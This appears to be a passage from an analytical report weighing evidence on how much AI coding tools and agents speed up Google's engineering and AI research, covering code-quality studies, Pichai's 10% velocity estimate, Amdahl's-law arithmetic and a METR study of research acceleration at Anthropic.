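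The lower revert rate is encouraging because larger changes have more room for mistakes. But AI-generated changes also contained a higher proportion of new code (a median of 83%, compared with 60%), and adding code is often less likely to break something that already works than editing existing code. Engineers may also have made the most delicate changes themselves. Tran and colleagues publish the ratio of the revert rates but not the rates themselves, so the difference could amount to very few changes.

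They also counted warnings from static analysis, which checks code automatically without running it. Per line of code, AI-generated C++ had 6% fewer warnings about correctness and safety than human-written C++, but 8% more about maintainability and 23% more about efficiency.

Most of the extra maintainability warnings are in a category called "Interface and Coupling Burden". Almost 99% of the warnings in that category came from two checks on header files, which tell one part of a program what other parts contain. One of the checks looks for files that list the wrong headers. Such mistakes are a nuisance, but most are easy to fix, and they are less serious than the poor design the category's name suggests.

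Little is known yet about whether AI-generated code is harder to change a year later. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that static analysis can't judge whether a program's overall design makes sense, and they don't report how often engineers later had to rewrite AI-generated lines. Code submitted in March 2026 had been in use for only a few weeks when their data ended. Outside Google, He and colleagues found a long-term rise in the complexity of open-source projects that adopted Cursor.

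### What tests and reviewers can miss

Compilers and tests are good at catching code that doesn't run or gives a wrong answer in a case someone thought to test. Reviewers can catch confusing names, missing cases and code that works but solves the wrong problem. Compilers, tests and reviewers are all worse at catching wasteful code.

AI-generated code had 39% more warnings about missed chances to hand data over instead of copying it. For example, a C++ function that passes a list of a million items to another function can hand over the list itself, which is almost instant, or make a complete copy, which takes time and memory. The result is the same, so the tests pass either way. AI-generated code also contained about twice as many loops and made less use of shared libraries, which specialists have often optimized.

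This seems to have increased the use of computing resources. Over the year, the computing power used by functions written mostly by AI grew to 1.31 times its starting level, compared with 1.25 times for functions written mostly by people, a difference of about 5%. The difference for memory was about 8%. The comparison adjusted for how heavily engineers had edited each function, but engineers may still have used AI more on functions whose use was about to grow. The percentages also apply only to these functions, so Google's total computing bill would have risen by less.

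Tran and colleagues found no clear link between a review's length or number of rounds and whether inefficient code got through.

Better instructions helped a little. The researchers had a model rewrite 50 functions, and specific advice about common inefficiencies cut the average number of warnings per function from 1.26 to 1.12. They also scored each rewrite 1 if it ran more efficiently than the original, 0.5 if it was about the same and 0 if it was worse. With the advice, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.39, which they present as a 31% improvement. That is still below 0.5, which means the model made functions less efficient more often than it improved them.

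AI can also make existing code more efficient. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* describes ECO, a system that searches Google's code for known inefficiencies and has a model propose fixes for people to review. ECO has made over 6,400 changes, averaging about four lines each, and more than 99.5% of them worked in production. Small, targeted edits are much easier to check than a thousand lines from an agent, so this success rate is weak evidence about the quality of AI-written code in general.

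### Does the saved time come back as checking?

On a hopeful reading, Google's safeguards work. AI-generated code breaks more builds, but automatic systems catch those failures with little effort, reviewers deal with much of the rest, and engineers revert slightly fewer changes. Reviews are longer, but they look modest for changes of that size. If so, engineers keep most of the time they save in writing code.

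The less hopeful reading is that the work has moved to stages that Google measures less well. Engineers spend time correcting drafts before anyone else sees them, reviewers handle more objections, and some problems remain after submission. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* doesn't report the hours authors and reviewers spent, so it can't show how much of the time saved goes to this work.

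The evidence on sudden failures fits the optimistic view fairly well, and it seems unlikely that checking takes up all the time AI saves. There is less evidence on slower problems, such as wasted computing power and code that nobody fully understands, and it is somewhat worse for AI.

The balance could also change as the amount of code grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports on a company that had set out to double its output, where the average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. If the same people review one another's work, each has about twice as many changes to read.

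Google has also automated parts of code review. Its AutoCommenter tool, which checks changes against the company's coding practices, serves tens of thousands of developers. But *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) warns that when one model writes a change and another approves it, there is little independent evidence that the change is sound. Two models trained on similar code may well overlook the same flaw, such as an unnecessary copy.

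## How much faster does Google work as a whole?

An estimate of the overall gain has to count both the time AI saves in writing code and the time people spend checking it. In June 2025, Pichai said that AI had raised engineering velocity across Google by 10%. That is well below the 21% time saving in the randomised trial and the sixfold speedup in the migration. Such a gap is to be expected, because AI speeds up only part of an engineer's work.

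### Where does the 10% come from?

In an interview published as Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Pichai said Google estimated that AI had increased its engineering velocity by 10%. He said the increase was tough to measure, but that Google tried to do so rigorously. He also mentioned that around 30% of Google's code used AI suggestions, but called the increase in velocity "the most important metric".

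Pichai didn't define velocity. It could mean changelists per engineer, or how quickly projects launch, which would also reflect delays in review and release. He also gave no range or baseline, so the 10% could be a gain over having no AI or over the simpler tools of a few years earlier.

Pichai's 10% estimate may partly rest on the adoption study of Transform Code, whose data ended six months before the interview. About two thirds of the developers in that study had adopted the tool. If they submitted 17.5% more changelists because of it, and all the developers had started with the same output, the whole group's output would have risen by about 12%. This is close to Pichai's figure, but the link is only a guess. If Google used the study, any bias in it would carry over to the 10%, and neither figure would be independent evidence for the other.

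As Pichai pointed out, a 10% gain is still a lot for a company with tens of thousands of engineers. If 30,000 engineers each get 10% more done, they produce as much as 33,000 would have before. Pichai planned to hire more engineers anyway, because there was more to build. The value of Google's software may rise by less than 10%, since teams presumably do their most useful work first.

Fridman guessed in the same conversation that AI had made him about five times as productive in the programming he does on the side. Even if that is right, it doesn't contradict Pichai, because someone who codes alone has no colleagues to wait for and much less existing code to break.

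Google doesn't appear to have updated the 10% figure. In April 2026, Pichai told investors that engineers were building faster, but didn't say by how much. The large speedups he has quoted since then are for single projects, such as the sixfold speedup for the migration and the eightfold speedup forecast for Chrome. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) calls the time claims "pretty impossible to fact-check".

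### From one task to a working week

Suppose AI affects a fraction f of an engineer's working time and cuts the time for that work by a fraction r. Total working time then falls by

f × r.

In the trial, AI reduced the time spent on the task by about 21%. If it does the same for a third of a 40-hour week, it saves 2.8 of those 13.3 hours, or 7% of the week. If it does so for two thirds of the week, it saves 14%.

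Both values of f are assumptions. Finding the real one would take data on how Google's engineers divide their time, and a judgment about which activities AI speeds up as much as it did the trial's logging task. The published studies cover only parts of this. Frömmgen and colleagues, for example, found that engineers actively work for about an hour on a changelist after sending it for review, but converting that to a share of the week would require knowing how many changelists each engineer handles.

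The calculation can also start from Pichai's estimate of a 10% gain. Getting 10% more done in the same hours is equivalent to taking about 9% less time for the same work. With the trial's r of 21%, f would have to be about 43%, which is believable, so the estimate and the trial are compatible. This is a weak test, however, because the trial's result is so uncertain. If r were 40%, f would need to be only 23%, and if r were 5%, no value of f could produce a 10% gain.

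As r grows, the work that AI doesn't touch sets the limit:

| Time saved on affected work (r) | Extra output if f is one third | Extra output if f is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 8% | 16% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 90% | 43% | 150% |
| 100% | 50% | 200% |

In the last row, AI does its part of the work instantly and perfectly. An engineer who used to spend a third of the week on that work still has the other two thirds to do, so output rises by only half. Most of that gain is already there when AI makes the affected work ten times as fast (the 90% row). Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law, which comes from the study of programs that run partly on many processors at once.

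So once AI is fairly good at writing code, improving it further matters less than extending it to other work. If an agent halves the time for every task it handles, raising f, the share of working time those tasks originally took, from one third to two thirds lifts the gain in output from 20% to 50%. The agent could reach that larger share by taking on debugging, documentation or part of the design.

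The formula leaves out work that AI creates. In the first example, AI saved 2.8 hours a week. If the same engineer spends an extra hour reading colleagues' larger changes, the saving drops to 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of the week.

It also leaves out dependencies between teams. If five teams must each finish a component before a product can launch, and AI helps four of them finish a month early, the launch date doesn't move because the fifth team still isn't done. The four teams can start something else, so the company gains output, but anyone who measured velocity by launch dates would see no change.

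### Why not combine the figures?

It is tempting to put Google's results together into one better estimate, but they measure different things.

| Estimate | Compared with | Whose work | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% less time | The same task with three AI features switched off | 96 engineers new to the code | Minutes on one task |
| 17.5% more changelists | Engineers who hadn't adopted Transform Code | About 36,000 adopters | Changelists a month |
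| Migration six times as fast | A year earlier, or work by hand | People moving machine-learning models to JAX | Probably hours of human work |
| 10% more velocity | Not stated | Engineers across Google | Not stated |

Multiplying these three gains would count the same benefit several times. A 21% cut in time means about 27% more tasks per hour, so the product would be 1.27 × 1.175 × 1.10, or about 1.64, which implies a 64% gain. But if an engineer finishes a change early thanks to AI and uses the time to write another, the time saved, the extra changelist and the rise in company velocity are all the same benefit.

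The baselines also differ. The trial's control group worked without code completion, while engineers who hadn't adopted Transform Code could still use completion, so the 17.5% excludes most of completion's effect.

Averaging the figures is no better. The mean of 27%, 17.5%, 10% and 500% (six times as fast) is about 139%, which would mean Google's engineers get more than twice as much done, but nearly all of that increase comes from a single migration.

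Savings can be added together if they don't overlap and each is expressed as a share of all engineering time. Suppose migrations like the move to JAX took up 2% of Google's engineering time. Making them six times as fast would save five sixths of that, or about 1.7% of all engineering time. If everyday coding tools saved another 7%, the total saving would be 8.7%. This calculation requires knowing how much time engineers spend on each kind of work, which affects the total more than the largest speedup does.

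### Does AI research speed up by as much?

Google's studies cover software engineering, which is only part of AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, defines AI research and development as the scientific and engineering work that improves what AI systems can do. It reports that some observers see the use of AI in this work as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

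A researcher writes the code for an experiment, runs it, studies the results and decides what to try next. If the coding takes three days, the run seven and the analysis two, cutting the coding time by 21% shortens the cycle from 12 days to about 11.4, a saving of 5%. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the cycle would take nine days.

Researchers can start a second experiment while the first is running, but they may run short of chips. In July 2026, Pichai told investors that Google remained "supply constrained" as customers used its models more. Research presumably competes with those customers for some of the same hardware. In that case, faster coding would mainly lengthen the queue of experiments.

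But AI can also help with parts of research that the engineering studies didn't measure. It might suggest a better experiment, or find a way to train a model with less computing power. If one experiment in ten gives a useful result and AI raises that to two in ten, researchers get twice as many useful results from the same chips, even if nobody writes code any faster. The engineering figures could therefore understate AI's effect on research as easily as overstate it.

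*DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) summarises an interview that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gave to the *Financial Times* in November 2026. Kavukcuoglu said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. The AI helps researchers design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find faults, but he did not claim that the process runs by itself.

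Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but that is a poor measure of how fast its researchers work. Pichai had told investors on July 22 that pre-training for Gemini 4, the first and largest stage of training, was already under way. The first model came out about twelve weeks later, and several of the models may share the same underlying training. The closely spaced releases could reflect how Google chose to package one long project as much as a faster way of working.

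AI made 91.3% of DeepMind's code changes as of September 2026, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Only 11.9% of pull requests counted as fully autonomous, meaning people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions.

The percentages show that people stay involved in most changes at DeepMind, but not how much time they spend on them or how much faster the research goes. Huxiu goes too far in inferring that the other 88.1% still needed people to set the direction, correct the AI repeatedly or rewrite core parts. People may have given only three short instructions, which could take a minute, or rewritten a core component, which could take a week. Someone could also have spent hours checking an "autonomous" change.

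### What a study of Anthropic found

Better evidence on research speed comes from another AI company, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation of the company by METR, which also ran the trials with open-source developers. METR looked at employee surveys, staffing, the growth in computing power, and the performance of released and unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 people.

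It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

The range is wide, from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. The estimate still measures research progress more directly than any count of code, because it is based on how good the models become.

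A doubling at Anthropic in 2026 and a 10% gain at Google in 2025 can both be right, because the doubling is in how fast models improve and the 10% is in engineers' output, mostly on products such as search and advertising. Anthropic's result doesn't necessarily apply to Google DeepMind, which has different models, people and computing resources. But it is a good reason not to treat 10% as a ceiling on how much AI can speed up research at Google.

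People disagree about whether the acceleration will compound, with each improvement in AI making the next one come sooner. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, argues that Anthropic has already passed a threshold in its own safety policy, set at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

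Huxiu expects the opposite. Training a large model takes months, building new data centres takes years, and each further improvement needs more experiments than the last. New ideas are also hard to evaluate automatically outside areas such as mathematics and games. These limits are real, but they don't show when progress would slow. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Its view deserves more weight for that period because it examined a company's internal data.

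### How much have newer tools changed the answer?

The evidence on Google's engineers is old for such a fast-moving field. The trial and the adoption study were based on 2024 tools, and even Pichai's 10% figure is well over a year old.

Tabachnyk and colleagues describe three stages of AI in software engineering. In the first, AI speeds up engineers in some tasks, and in the second, it carries out whole tasks under supervision. In the third, it might detect a problem in a running service's logs, write a fix, release it as an experiment and measure the result, with people reviewing where needed. Code completion and Transform Code belong to the first stage. The researchers wrote that companies hadn't yet used agents for long enough to give the same depth of insight.

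By April 2026, Pichai was describing Google's work as "truly agentic", according to Semafor. An engineer can start an agent on a long task, then do something else or start a second agent. For an hour of the agent's work, the engineer spends perhaps a few minutes giving instructions and some time checking the result. None of the tools in the 2024 studies could save time this way.

The tools have also improved and are more widely used. Google's agent for repairing programs on Arm processors more than doubled its success rate in about a year. Tabachnyk and colleagues report that Transform Code, a much simpler tool, doubled its weekly users and received 3.5 times as many instructions over three months. A study of its first adopters in 2024 would have missed most of that growth. In the interview with Fridman, Pichai said he expected the next big gain to come from more reliable agents.

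However, people still have to check AI's work, which has already slowed some of Google's migrations. More code also means more changes that affect one another, and agents can't settle a disagreement between two teams about what to build. Tabachnyk and colleagues expected AI assistance to progress gradually.

Invented numbers can illustrate the gap between the two cases. Suppose agents cut the time needed for two thirds of the work engineers do by 60%, but extra checking and coordination take up 10% of the original working week. The net time saving is 30%, and output rises by 43%. If agents cut the time needed for only half of the work by 40%, with the same extra checking and coordination, the net saving is 10% and output rises by 11%, slightly more than Pichai's figure from 2025.

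The gain at Google by late 2026 is probably larger than 10%. Engineers have moved a lot of work to agents, and they probably would not have done so for more than a year unless it saved more time than completion and short edits did. Doubling the company's output would be much harder, because agents would have to take over two thirds of all engineering work and cut the time it takes by three quarters, without adding work for the people who check it.

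Google's own rules partly determine how much checking remains. If the company can safely approve more agent-written code centrally, as it did with simple changes in the move to Arm, review time need not grow with the amount of code.
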